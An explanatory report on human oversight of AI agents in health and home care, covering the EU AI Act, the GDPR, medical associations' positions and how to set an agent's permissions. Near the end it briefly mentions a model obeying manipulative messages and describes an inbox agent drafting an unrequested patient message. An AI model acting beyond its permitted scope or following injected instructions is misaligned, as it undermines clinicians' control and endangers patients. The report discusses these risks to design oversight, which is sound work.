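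Many reminder and companion systems fit neither route, because they aren't medical devices that need third-party assessment and don't decide who gets public services or emergency help. Companions that infer emotions from someone's face or voice are an exception, because Annex III lists emotion recognition separately. Validaitor, which sells AI compliance software, says that scheduling, transcription, billing and clinician-reviewed letters usually fall outside both routes. Lighter duties still apply. A chatbot for patients must make clear that it is an AI, and any organisation using AI must help its staff learn about it.

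The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of 2026. Some of the examples may change before then.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for regulated products. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An agent that ranks people for home-care hours therefore comes under Article 14 eight months before an agent that calculates doses.

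If a provider placed a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. How the significant-change rule applies to agents is uncertain, because suppliers update them often and may replace the underlying model. A care service that signs a contract in 2027 should ask which updates the supplier would treat as a significant change.

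Annex I of the Act sorts product laws into Section A, where the high-risk requirements apply in full, and Section B, where almost none of them apply directly. In the Omnibus, legislators moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. If an assistive robot that fetches and carries in someone's home is machinery but not a medical device, Article 14 will not apply to it directly, and any duty to design it for human oversight will have to come from machinery law.

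The legislators also gave the Commission a new power that could affect medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because a product law already gives equal or better protection. Those articles include Article 14, so the Commission could reduce what the maker of a medical agent has to build for oversight, provided the overall level of protection stays the same. It could not use this power to reduce a hospital's duties under Article 26, which is outside that range.

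The consultancy Donawa reports that MedTech Europe, a manufacturers' trade association, will press for a further change, under which the high-risk requirements would apply to medical technology only through the device laws, with no duplicate assessment. The EU is revising those laws, so how the Act applies to medical devices could change again before 2028.

For now, the body that checks a device under medical device law also checks it against the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, in a single assessment. According to OpenRegulatory's guide, manufacturers can build the AI Act's controls into their existing quality system and technical files, as long as they meet both laws in full.

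### What Article 14 requires people to be able to do

The Omnibus left Article 14 unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text in force since 27 July 2026, has five paragraphs.

Under paragraph 1, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These risks include those from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a tired nurse approving a page of orders at once.

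Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. A more autonomous agent therefore needs more oversight than a program that only answers questions. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists the overseers' powers and requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables them to use these powers, "as appropriate and proportionate". The third column below sorts the powers into in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command, which is an interpretation because the Act does not classify them this way.

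| Point | What overseers must be able to do | Kind of power | In the invented home-care service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(a)** | Understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and detect anomalies | On the loop | A coordinator sees that the agent has postponed a blood test tied to a prescription |
| **(b)** | Stay aware of automation bias | Mainly in the loop | A nurse learns how many of the planted wrong orders she approved |
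| **(c)** | Interpret the output correctly | In the loop and on the loop | The nurse can open the discharge letter behind a proposed dose |
| **(d)** | Decide not to use the system in a particular situation | In command | A nurse takes one person off the agent after a hospital stay |
| **(d)** | Disregard, override or reverse an output | In the loop before it takes effect, in command afterwards | The nurse cancels an order before the pharmacy hands over the medicine |
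| **(e)** | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | On the loop for one fault, in command for the whole service | The duty manager halts all orders while confirmed reminders continue |

Points (a) to (c) concern what an overseer knows, and points (d) and (e) concern what she can do. She needs both, since a nurse, for example, must be able to tell that the agent has gone wrong and have a means of halting its order. The section "Making the power to stop and overrule work in daily use" covers how a service designs the safe state in point (e).

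Point (b) only requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The Pakistani trial of AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness does not remove the bias.

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by features such as their faces. No deployer may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control. This is the only paragraph of Article 14 that expressly requires approval before each action.

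Article 14 does not use the phrase "human in command", but the concept's influence is visible in point (d), which uses very similar words for two elements of the 2019 definition, not using the system in a particular situation and overriding it. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article by the lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło in In Principle, explains that the Act also refers to the 2019 guidelines in its recitals, the introductory passages that help courts interpret the law. Recital 7 lists the guidelines among the texts that the high-risk rules should take into account, and recital 27 repeats their general account of human agency and oversight. Recital 73 describes overseers who can decide whether, when and how to intervene.

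Article 14 is narrower than human-in-command as the expert group described it in 2019. The group included a system's wider economic and social effects, whereas Article 14 is limited to health, safety and fundamental rights. It also does not require anyone to ask whether a care service should use an agent for a task at all, the question the EESC started with in 2017.

### What the provider and the deployer must each do

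The provider must build the oversight powers in Article 14 into the product or specify them for the deployer, and describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use. It must also manage risks, make the system record events automatically, and monitor the system's performance after sale.

The deployer has to put oversight into practice. Under Article 26 it must:

- use the system according to the instructions
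- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions
- report serious incidents
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

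The person overseeing the system must have authority as well as training. A home-care service doesn't comply if the well-trained nurse it names as overseer needs a manager's permission to halt an order. The service also needs another way to remind people to take their medicines, because it may be required to suspend the system.

Read literally, the Act does not require a deployer to have a human oversee the system. It specifies who should be assigned oversight and requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, but Wojdyło points out that a careless provider might leave oversight out of those instructions. He calls this an essential defect of the Act but concludes that the duty still exists, because the instructions must describe the oversight measures and the recitals treat oversight as necessary for safety. On his reading, a deployer may choose how to organise oversight but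 may not omit it.

This reading is more convincing because the alternative would let a hospital buy a system with a stop button without assigning anyone to use it. A service can avoid the uncertainty by buying only products whose instructions describe human oversight.

Article 27 also requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess how certain high-risk systems will affect people's fundamental rights before using them. The assessment must describe how the organisation will carry out human oversight. The Omnibus lets organisations refer to a data protection assessment they have already made instead of repeating it.

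Someone who uses an AI system for purely personal purposes is not a deployer under the Act, so the deployer's duties do not apply to them. If a woman buys a care agent for her father and manages it from her phone, the provider's duties still apply if the product is high-risk, but she has no legal duty to monitor it or keep logs. If a home-care service runs the same product for him, the service has those duties. The section "Assistive care when the person receiving it is in command" discusses household use further.

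### Whether limits set beforehand can satisfy Article 14

Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether a provider can satisfy Article 14 mainly by having people set limits before the agent acts. Much of the case for human-in-command oversight of agents that act frequently depends on the answer.

Baum and colleagues argue that such limits are compatible with Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective. They propose a written agenda of rules, values and escalation conditions, which people revise after inspecting what the agent did. They link what this approach requires to the powers in paragraph 4. People must be able to inspect the agent's whole course of action, which serves monitoring under point (a). They must be able to state the reasons behind the rules in a form the agent can follow, which helps them interpret its output under point (c). They must also be able to revise the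 rules, which, together with automatic triggers that hand a case to a person, supports the powers to override and stop under points (d) and (e).

*Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces Article 14 back through the Commission's earlier papers. The Commission's 2020 White Paper gave four examples of human oversight: a person validates an output before it takes effect, a person reviews it afterwards, a person monitors the running system and can switch it off, or the designers build in limits at which the system must hand over to a person. The Commission therefore counted preset limits as oversight before it proposed the Act. Recital 73 also mentions built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

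Paragraph 5 sets an explicit approval rule for biometric identification, which also suggests that the legislators did not mean to require approval of every action elsewhere.

Wojdyło makes the best case against relying on limits alone. He accepts that high-level oversight might satisfy point (e), because a person can stop a faulty system and correct it for the future without having followed each action. He objects based on point (d), which requires an overseer to be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output. If nobody can reverse the output, the only remaining protection is to decide against using the system before the effect occurs, and a person can't do that without knowing about the situation. He concludes that a person must be aware of each individual process in advance when outputs are irreversible.

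Wojdyło's example is a system that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it suspects of cheating. A removed student has lost the exam, and a later review cannot restore the lost time, so a person would have to look at each case before the removal. Wojdyło accepts that this will make some systems slower and thinks real oversight may require the delay. He stresses that his interpretation is not the only possible one.

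Wojdyło defines human in command narrowly, as supervision of overall results without attention to individual cases. Baum and colleagues describe an agenda that includes conditions under which the agent must stop and ask a person. If such a condition covers every irreversible action, both positions lead to the same arrangement. Both also allow an agent to make reversible changes on its own, such as moving a visit, with human review afterwards.

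They differ on actions that are irreversible and too frequent to review, such as medicine reminders. If the hypothetical agent were high-risk and sent reminders only from a list a nurse had confirmed, Baum and colleagues would presumably accept this, because the nurse has set the limit and can revise it. Under Wojdyło's reading, the service could argue that the nurse has seen the content of each reminder in advance. But her knowledge goes out of date. In the kidney case, a list confirmed on day 1 would have been wrong by day 9, when the woman fell ill.

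Neither side has a decisive argument. Wojdyło's reading gives proper weight to the words of point (d) but less to the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 requires that people be *able* to intervene, not that they review everything. Baum and colleagues do not match any part of their proposal to point (b) on automation bias. They limit their account of responsibility to a single person who supervises agents, and say it needs more work before it fits institutions, which include hospitals and care services. They also doubt that current agents have the properties their proposal requires, and recommend postponing high-risk uses until agents do.

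A provider who relies on limits alone for serious and irreversible actions therefore takes a legal risk. It is safer to have a person decide before each such action wherever staff can handle the number of decisions. Where they can't, the limits should at least expire when the condition of the person receiving care changes, so that a nurse has to confirm the medicine list again after an illness or a hospital stay.

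Official guidance could settle part of the dispute. The Commission's draft of May 2026 covers only classification, but it promised separate guidelines on the requirements. The Omnibus requires these to cover Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include both oversight articles. It also requires the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining parts of the Act with product laws, such as those on medical devices, and to request technical standards that help manufacturers meet both. Until these appear, providers have to work out for themselves what effective oversight of an agent means.

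### Automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to automated decisions, whether or not a system is high-risk. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand human intervention. The conditions are stricter for decisions that rely on health data, which usually require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

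Most of the invented home-care agent's actions are not decisions of this kind, because a reminder or a changed visit time rarely affects someone as much as a legal decision would. Ending a person's evening visits because the agent has classified her as no longer needing them probably would affect her that much.

A service cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone approve the result as a formality. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same logic, if a coordinator cuts visits whenever the agent gives someone a low need score, the agent's score may be the decision. The EDPS's presumption about heavily used recommendations, described in the previous section, rests on a similar idea.

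Unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, which gives powers to the staff who oversee the system, Article 22 of the GDPR gives rights to the person receiving care. That person can ask a human to look at their case without knowing how the agent works or waiting for a nurse to notice a problem.

### The home-care agent's legal position

The legal position of the invented agent depends on what the software company says it is for:

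| Version of the agent | Likely status | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Sends reminders from a confirmed list, repeats orders, books visits and messages a nurse | Probably not high-risk | Not at all, unless its purpose changes |
| Also ranks people for limited home-care hours on behalf of a local authority | High-risk under Annex III, point 5(a) | 2 December 2027 |
| Also decides whose emergency message gets an ambulance first, without assessing symptoms | High-risk under Annex III, point 5(d) | 2 December 2027 |
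| Also calculates dose changes from blood pressure readings | High-risk as a medical device in class IIa or above | 2 August 2028 |

Small additions can move the agent from the first row to another. For example, a service might want it to sort incoming messages so that the nurse sees the worst ones first. An agent that only forwards every message containing certain words is probably not a medical device, but one that judges how serious the symptoms are may be, even if the service added the feature to improve safety. The service should settle this with the software company before switching the feature on, because changing the agent's purpose could make the service the provider.

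In the earlier examples, the basic version created the risk of kidney injury and recorded a wrong dose after a hospital stay. The AI Act does not require a stop button or a trained overseer for this version. The service can still write the powers from Article 14 into its contract with the software company, including a way for a nurse to halt one person's orders without interrupting anyone's reminders.

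## What health organizations and health laws ask for

Medical associations, the World Health Organization and some US states have their own expectations of AI in care, which can apply to an agent that the EU AI Act does not cover. They differ most on whether a person must approve what the system does. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) requires a physician to review every output before it affects clinical care. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, published a framework in October 2026 that lets an agent's authority grow or shrink with the evidence. Texas and Arizona have passed narrower laws on who may refuse to pay for treatment.

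### Control without approval of every output

The World Health Organization (WHO) set a baseline in 2021 with *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*. The first of its six principles is to protect human autonomy, meaning that people stay in control of health systems and medical decisions. The WHO accepted that oversight can vary with risk, provided it is meaningful, and did not conclude that someone has to approve each output. Its examples of oversight include deciding whether to use AI for a particular decision, varying the level of human discretion, and making sure clinicians can override the system. These examples closely resemble the 2019 European definition of human in command.

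The 2021 guidance also describes "human warranty", under which professionals, patients and designers agree on the critical points at which people will supervise a system during development and in use. In the invented home-care service, one such point might be a person's return from hospital, when the old medicine list is most likely to be wrong.

In 2024 the WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images. It warned of automation bias and recommended that governments require independent audits after release when developers or health services deploy such a model at large scale. Neither document has separate rules for agents.

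AI governance was on the agenda of the 79th World Health Assembly, the 2026 meeting of the WHO's member states. The World Medical Association made a statement there with other bodies that together represent 47 million dentists, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and physiotherapists. They said AI must support, not replace, the relationship between patient and health professional. This principle leaves open how often the professional has to step in.

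### A physician before every output

The World Medical Association, an international federation of national medical associations, has the strictest rule, which it calls "physician in the loop". A licensed physician, not just any user, must review all AI outputs before they affect clinical care and keep final authority over them. When several professions work together, the others should have a say, but the physician keeps ultimate clinical responsibility.

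The physician rule would change who approves prescription orders for the invented home-care agent. In the arrangement from "When approval of each action works and when it fails", a nurse approves the ten changed orders a day. Under the rule, she could check them first, but a doctor would have to make the final decision. This would take about half an hour of a doctor's time, and a doctor has to sign many of those orders anyway.

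The medicine reminders are more difficult. Each one affects what somebody swallows, so the association's definition, read literally, would require a physician to review every reminder. A more workable reading is that the physician reviews the medicine list, which the reminders repeat. The definition does not settle which reading is right.

Other parts of the statement are less absolute. In the preamble, the World Medical Association accepts that AI may perform "specific, well-defined tasks" independently, though always under human accountability. It also asks that the level of explanation match the clinical risk and the degree of autonomy people have given the system, which suggests that it expects some systems to have autonomy. For administrative uses, it asks only for appropriate human oversight. The preamble and the definition are hard to reconcile for a clinical task, and a service that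 wants to follow the association should treat the definition as the rule because it is more specific.

Several of the association's other demands are useful whether or not a physician approves everything:

- Clinicians and patients should be able to question, review or override a recommendation.
- Organisations should keep staff able to work without the AI, through simulation exercises and written procedures for when it fails.
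- Monitoring should look for declining performance as patients or clinical practice change, especially in groups that the training data represented poorly.
- Organisations should track how the AI's recommendations relate to the final clinical decisions.

The last of these could show whether approval has any effect.

The association's statement also restricts how organisations may use data about clinicians. This affects the test in which a service plants wrong orders to see whether nurses catch them, because the test records which nurse missed which error. An organisation may use such identifiable data only for clinical, educational or quality-improvement purposes that it has disclosed to the clinicians and that they have agreed to. It may not use the data to punish them or to set unrealistic quotas. The home-care service should therefore tell its nurses that it will plant errors, though not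 when, and agree beforehand on who sees the results.

Patients should be able to refuse AI-mediated care and ask for a purely human assessment, but only "where feasible". That condition matters in home care, where a service that has replaced its telephone staff with an agent may no longer have a human alternative to offer.

### Authority that an agent has to earn

The AMA released its framework for agentic AI in clinical roles on 13 October 2026. Kallur, who co-wrote a summary for the National Law Review, quotes the framework's central principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". An agent can therefore gain or lose authority, and its oversight can change, as the evidence, performance, risk or technology changes.

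The framework consists of four questions. The right-hand column below applies them to one function of the invented home-care agent, the unchanged repeat order.

| Question | What the AMA wants providers to establish | Invented home-care agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Function:** what clinical function does the AI perform? | Its task, intended use, patient population and clinical setting | It reorders existing medicines for 200 people living at home |
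| **Evidence and risk:** what shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails? | Performance, safety, clinical benefit, fit with the population, and uncertainty, with a stricter review where failure would do more harm | Results from people over 75 who take several medicines. The worst likely failure is renewing a medicine that should have ended |
| **Authority and oversight:** what may it do, and under what conditions? | Its permitted scope of action, and the human or institutional oversight needed for safe use | It may renew a long-term medicine within set quantities, but a nurse decides on any medicine prescribed for a short course |
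| **Accountability:** who is responsible for risks and outcomes? | Responsibility according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or reduce harm | The software company answers for faults in the ordering function, and the service's managers answer for the limits they chose |

Providers should revisit the second and third questions often, using what they learn from monitoring. If the software company replaces the agent's underlying model, for instance, last year's results may no longer apply to the product in use.

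The third question matters most for human-in-command oversight. "Human or institutional" oversight could mean a physician who approves each order or a committee that sets limits and reviews the results. The framework therefore allows physicians to approve each order but does not always require it.

If managers give a nurse 2.4 seconds to approve each action, she has formal authority but little ability to prevent harm. Under the AMA's criteria, much of the responsibility would then fall on the managers who set the pace.

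The four questions do not specify how much evidence is enough or who judges it. A supplier could present a test with actors as evidence, and an eager hospital could accept it. "Setting the limits of what the agent may do alone" covers how to extend an agent's authority in stages. The framework is not binding, though Kallur considers it a useful template.

Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the AMA soon followed its agentic framework with another on how to divide responsibility for clinical AI's decisions, actions and failures among different parties. On 9 November, the AMA's delegates voted to seek laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. They also want the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, rather than the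 physician, to be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient.

Doctors who fear a lawsuit for overriding an AI have a reason to accept its advice even when they doubt it. Laws protecting doctors who override an AI would reduce that risk. But the wording would matter, because protection for every refusal would also shield a doctor who ignored good advice out of habit. For now, this protection is only a lobbying proposal and does not change anyone's liability.

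### The AMA's limits on autonomy

At the American Medical Association's (AMA) annual meeting in June 2026, delegates adopted policies stating that AI should be an assistive tool, not "an autonomous decision-maker", and that physicians should oversee any use of it in patient care. In August, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework on the physician's role. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the framework accepts that individual tasks will change with technology but insists that doctors remain central to care. The AMA has also ruled out licensing AI as a physician, as its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* explains.

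These positions are consistent if "clinical authority" means permission to carry out a function within limits, rather than the standing of a doctor. An agent could then earn permission to renew a blood pressure medicine while a physician remains responsible for the treatment. But the October framework covers triage and diagnosis as well as documentation, and an agent that diagnoses patients without a physician's review is hard to describe as assistive. If the evidence for such an agent becomes strong, the AMA will probably have to choose between its principles.

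### Laws that reserve refusals to a person

Some US states require that a human make the decision when a health insurer refuses to pay for care. Insurers check whether treatment is medically necessary through utilization review. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes Senate Bill 815, a 2025 Texas law that the association supported. The law bars insurers and their agents from using algorithms or AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". Only a trained and qualified human reviewer may decide that treatment is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental. The state's insurance department may audit how health plans use AI in these reviews.

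Arizona's House Bill 2175, also from 2025, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review any denial of a claim or prior authorisation request on grounds that involve medical judgment before the insurer issues the denial. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source, which would include software.

The Arizona law allows a machine to recommend a denial and depends on the reviewer to think independently. The trials of automation bias give reason to doubt that a busy reviewer will always do so. The Texas law avoids part of this problem by keeping AI out of the denial, but its word "partly" is hard to apply. If software sorts requests into likely approvals and likely denials, and a physician then reads the likely denials expecting to refuse them, it's unclear whether the software has partly made the decision.

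Both laws restrict only refusals, so an insurer may still let software approve treatment. This distinction makes sense because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, whereas a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated. Denials on medical grounds also suit individual approval.

A home-care service could adopt the same asymmetry by letting its agent add a visit or alert a nurse on its own, but requiring a person to cancel a visit, close a request for help or postpone a test. In the kidney example, a nurse would then have seen the delayed blood test among a few reductions in care that day, rather than among 12,000 routine actions. But more treatment is not always safer, and this rule would not have stopped the repeat order for ibuprofen.

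Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes US Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal for legislation and other government action on AI. The proposal would let people find out when and how AI affected an important decision, challenge the result and get a timely review from a qualified person. It lists AI-assisted prior authorisation as an area that needs meaningful human oversight.

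The AMA similarly wants physicians with appropriate expertise to review insurers' coverage decisions, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. For these decisions, doctors' organisations are asking for a human decision in every case, although the AMA's agentic framework is more flexible about clinical work. The difference is defensible because an insurer saves money when its system denies care, and the patient has no say in how the insurer sets it up.

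### What organisations must set up and monitor

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and health-care group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. Its seven elements include a governance structure, transparency towards patients, quality monitoring after deployment, reporting of safety events, checks for risk and bias, and staff training. The guidance is voluntary and does not require a physician to approve every output. It mostly concerns the organisation that uses AI, so it covers a part of human command that a rule requiring physician approval can miss. For example, a hospital could have a doctor approve every output and still have nobody who notices that the system performs badly on one ward.

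In the AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*, delegates similarly call on developers and deployers to adopt governance in proportion to a system's intended use and potential harm. They also want health professionals to know whenever AI plays a part in delivering clinical care. In the kidney example, the doctor who signed the second ibuprofen order might have looked more closely if the request had included a note that an agent had sent it and nobody had examined the patient.

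The World Economic Forum's *Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities* presents an "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile" for agents in any industry. The profile is meant to make an agent's actions auditable and its limits enforceable, and to tie both to human responsibility throughout the agent's lifecycle. It is close to a written statement of what the agent is permitted to do, though a care service would have to add the clinical conditions itself.

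The table compares the main documents. Where a document leaves a point to the organisation, the organisation should write down its own answer.

| | Must a person approve each action? | Who sets the limits? | Who can override? | What needs monitoring? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WHO guidance** | No, oversight can vary with risk | Governments, developers and health services, each for their part | Clinicians | Safety and performance in use, with independent audits of widely used large models | No |
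| **World Medical Association** | Yes, a physician reviews all outputs that shape clinical care | Health organisations, with physicians taking part | The physician has final authority, and patients can challenge recommendations | Performance over time, results for under-represented groups, and how recommendations relate to decisions | No |
| **AMA agentic framework** | Only where evidence and risk call for it | The provider using the agent | Left to the provider's oversight arrangements | Whether evidence still supports the agent's authority | No |
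| **Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI** | No general rule | The organisation's governance structure | Left to the organisation | Quality, safety events, risk and bias | No |
| **Texas and Arizona laws** | Yes, for denials on medical grounds | The legislature | The human reviewer makes the decision | In Texas, the state may audit insurers' AI | Yes |

Only the two state laws are directly binding, and they apply to insurers. A hospital or home-care service can bind a supplier to the other documents' requirements by writing them into a contract.

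### Whether approval can ever end

Both medical associations would presumably want a physician to check an agent that has no track record. They disagree about whether a good track record can ever end that requirement.

The World Medical Association describes physician judgment as "both an ethical imperative and a practical necessity". Evidence bears more directly on the practical reason. If physicians must approve AI outputs because they catch errors, researchers can measure how many they catch, and a service can stop requiring approval where it adds nothing. In Google's test of g-AMIE, physicians' edits worsened more diagnoses than they improved, which is evidence against assuming that their review always helps.

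The practical case also includes keeping doctors skilled enough to take over, which matters more as agents improve. A doctor who has not adjusted a dose in two years will be a poor substitute when the agent fails. Approving an agent's proposals all day may not preserve that skill either, so the association's call for simulation exercises makes sense under both approaches.

The ethical argument is that patients are entitled to have someone who owes them a professional duty take responsibility for their treatment. An agent cannot owe such a duty, however accurate it is, so the argument does not depend on performance data. But this doesn't mean the responsible physician has to approve every output. Senior doctors already answer for the work of junior colleagues without checking every decision. The comparison is imperfect because junior doctors are themselves accountable and may notice something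 that nobody told them to look for. An agent therefore needs tighter limits, but the physician can be responsible for those limits.

The AMA's approach has the advantage of testing whether oversight and performance are good enough, while a doctor can satisfy a rule that requires approval by clicking "accept" without reading. The AMA's approach is also easier to sustain as AI spreads. JUCM reports that 81% of physicians in a 2026 AMA survey said they used AI at work, about twice the share in 2023.

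Its main weakness is that evidence about rare harm takes a long time to collect. Suppose the invented agent places 40 repeat orders a day and the first 1,000, placed over 25 days, cause no serious harm. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 1,000, or roughly 44 harmful orders a year. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below one a year, the service would need about 44,000 orders without serious harm, which would take three years. This assumes that staff would notice every harmful order and that the agent stays the same throughout, but suppliers update their models far more often than every three years.

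An agent's supplier often produces the evidence about it and gains when the agent is given more authority. Medical associations also have an interest, because they represent people whose work and income depend on keeping decisions with physicians. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but a service should want evidence from someone who doesn't sell the agent.

For the home-care service, the physician rule is the better default for the few decisions that change someone's treatment. Evidence is a better guide for frequent actions that staff can reverse. Under either approach, a short record without incidents should count for little when the possible harms are rare and serious.

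Neither approach would automatically have prevented the kidney injury. A doctor signed the second ibuprofen order, so a physician had reviewed that step. Moving the blood test looked like an administrative task, which the physician rule does not cover. Asking the AMA's first question could have revealed the risk, but only if the service had recognised that an agent can remove a safety check by moving an appointment. When a service lists its agent's functions, it should ask a clinician what each one could do to a patient, including those the supplier calls scheduling.

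## Setting the limits of what the agent may do alone

To define an agent's permitted scope, a service lists everything the agent could do and rates how serious the consequences would be if each action were wrong. It then decides whether the agent may take each action freely, must notify someone, must wait for approval, or may not take it at all. The managers are accountable for the result, but they need help from a clinician and from someone who knows what the agent can access.

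### Listing and rating the actions

The list should be based on what the agent's access allows it to do, not on the supplier's description of the product. If the agent's login can edit the medicine list, that action belongs on the list, even if nobody intends the agent to do it. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for leaders of academic medical centres, warns that many commercial tools request broad access to patient records during setup to simplify integration. It recommends an inventory of every tool that routes, submits, updates or schedules anything without a person approving each action. Many hospitals bought such tools before anyone there thought of them as agents.

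One software function may need several entries, because moving an ordinary visit and postponing the blood test in the kidney case carry very different risks. A service can stop splitting an entry once every case under it would get the same answer. The list should also include failures to act, such as not passing on a message about chest pain.

Each action then gets four ratings. Severity is the worst harm a wrong action could plausibly do to the people this service looks after. Reversibility is how long staff have to undo the action, and whether undoing it puts the person back where they were. Urgency is the harm that waiting for a human decision would do. The last rating is how soon someone would notice the error.

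Knowing that an agent's action can be reversed is of little use without knowing how long an error would take to discover. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* treats this delay as the safety variable that matters. In its example, an agent submits insurance authorisation requests, and an error is already in the insurer's system before anyone at the hospital looks at the case.

Urgency is often a reason to let the agent act without approval, even when the other ratings favor requiring it. If someone tells the agent that she has fallen and can't get up, waiting for approval could hurt her, while a false alarm would only mean an unnecessary phone call.

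### Choosing among four levels of permission

The ratings lead to one of four permissions:

- Prohibition, if the agent has no need to take the action, if a law or professional rule reserves it for a person, or if an error could do serious harm and neither software nor a reviewer could reliably recognise it.
- Approval first, if a wrong action could do serious harm before staff notice and undo it, and the action can wait.
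- Action with notice, if staff can reverse an error and a named person will read the notice while there is still time.
- Free action, if the harm would be minor, or if limits in the software rule out the serious errors.

When an action is serious, irreversible and too urgent to wait, the service has to compare the harm of a wrong action with the harm of not acting. After a fall, the agent should call for help and notify the nurse at the same time. If the nurse doesn't answer a question about insulin, the agent should not advise an extra dose itself, since a wrong dose could kill. It should try the next person on the list, and then the emergency services.

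### The R0 to R3 risk tiers

A service that wants a quicker first sort can start with the four tiers proposed in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 223 studies. The tiers are based on how severe and direct the harm would be if an agent were wrong. The two right-hand columns below apply them to the invented home-care agent.

| Tier | What an error could do | Action that seems to fit | Where the tier could mislead |
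|---|---|---|---|
| **R0**, administrative and operational | Mostly disrupt work or logistics, or breach privacy or compliance rules | Moving an appointment | If the appointment is a blood test, the move can injure someone |
| **R1**, information for patients | Misinform patients or weaken their self-management, without directly driving clinical action | Medicine reminder | At home, the person acts on it within minutes and no clinician stands in between |
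| **R2**, clinical decision support | Influence diagnosis, triage or treatment plans, even if a clinician signs off | Reporting to the nurse that someone takes her medicines as planned | It looks like a routine message |
| **R3**, direct or time-critical | Trigger immediate harm | Calling for help after a fall | Strict control could delay the help |

The scale has two strengths. The tier depends on the highest plausible harm in the intended workflow, so a long run of harmless cases doesn't lower it. R2 also accounts for harm that can occur even when a clinician signs off, which fits the evidence on automation bias. Xu and colleagues combine the tiers with levels of autonomy to suggest minimum oversight. They found no fully autonomous systems among those they reviewed, so their advice for full autonomy rests on judgment rather than experience. The tiers are not a legal classification, so an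 R0 action could still belong to a high-risk system under the EU AI Act.

The scale works badly when applied to a whole agent. The hypothetical home-care agent does work at every tier, but its highest plausible harm puts it in R3, so the service would have to treat a greeting like an emergency call. Rating each action separately solves that problem, but the scale would still omit reversibility and time to discovery, which determine whether an action calls for approval or notice.

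A fixed tier also misses changes in the patient. *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* gives an example close to the kidney case. Scheduling a follow-up visit is usually low-risk, but the risk rises if the patient has recently had low blood pressure or has rising creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys. The framework therefore recommends setting the risk according to the patient's state, any missing information and the consequences of a mistake. (It also reserves "human-in-command" for critical events such as shock, which is narrower than the meaning used here.)

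An agent can only respond to changes it knows about. A home-care service could handle this with a few crude conditions. Changes to a person's appointments would need approval for two weeks after a hospital stay, a new prescription or any report of illness. The agent should also need approval if it has no recent information about the person.

### Limits the software enforces

A service can limit an agent by instructing the model not to take an action, or by having other software block the action. Both may appear as "guardrails" in a product brochure, so the difference is easy to miss.

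An instruction works only if the model follows it. The model may misread it, lose track of it in a long exchange, or obey a message written to manipulate it. The model may also do more than anyone asked. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes an inbox agent that has permission to route messages. The agent infers that a test result needs follow-up and drafts a message to the patient that no clinician requested. It hasn't malfunctioned, but nobody planned for it to do this.

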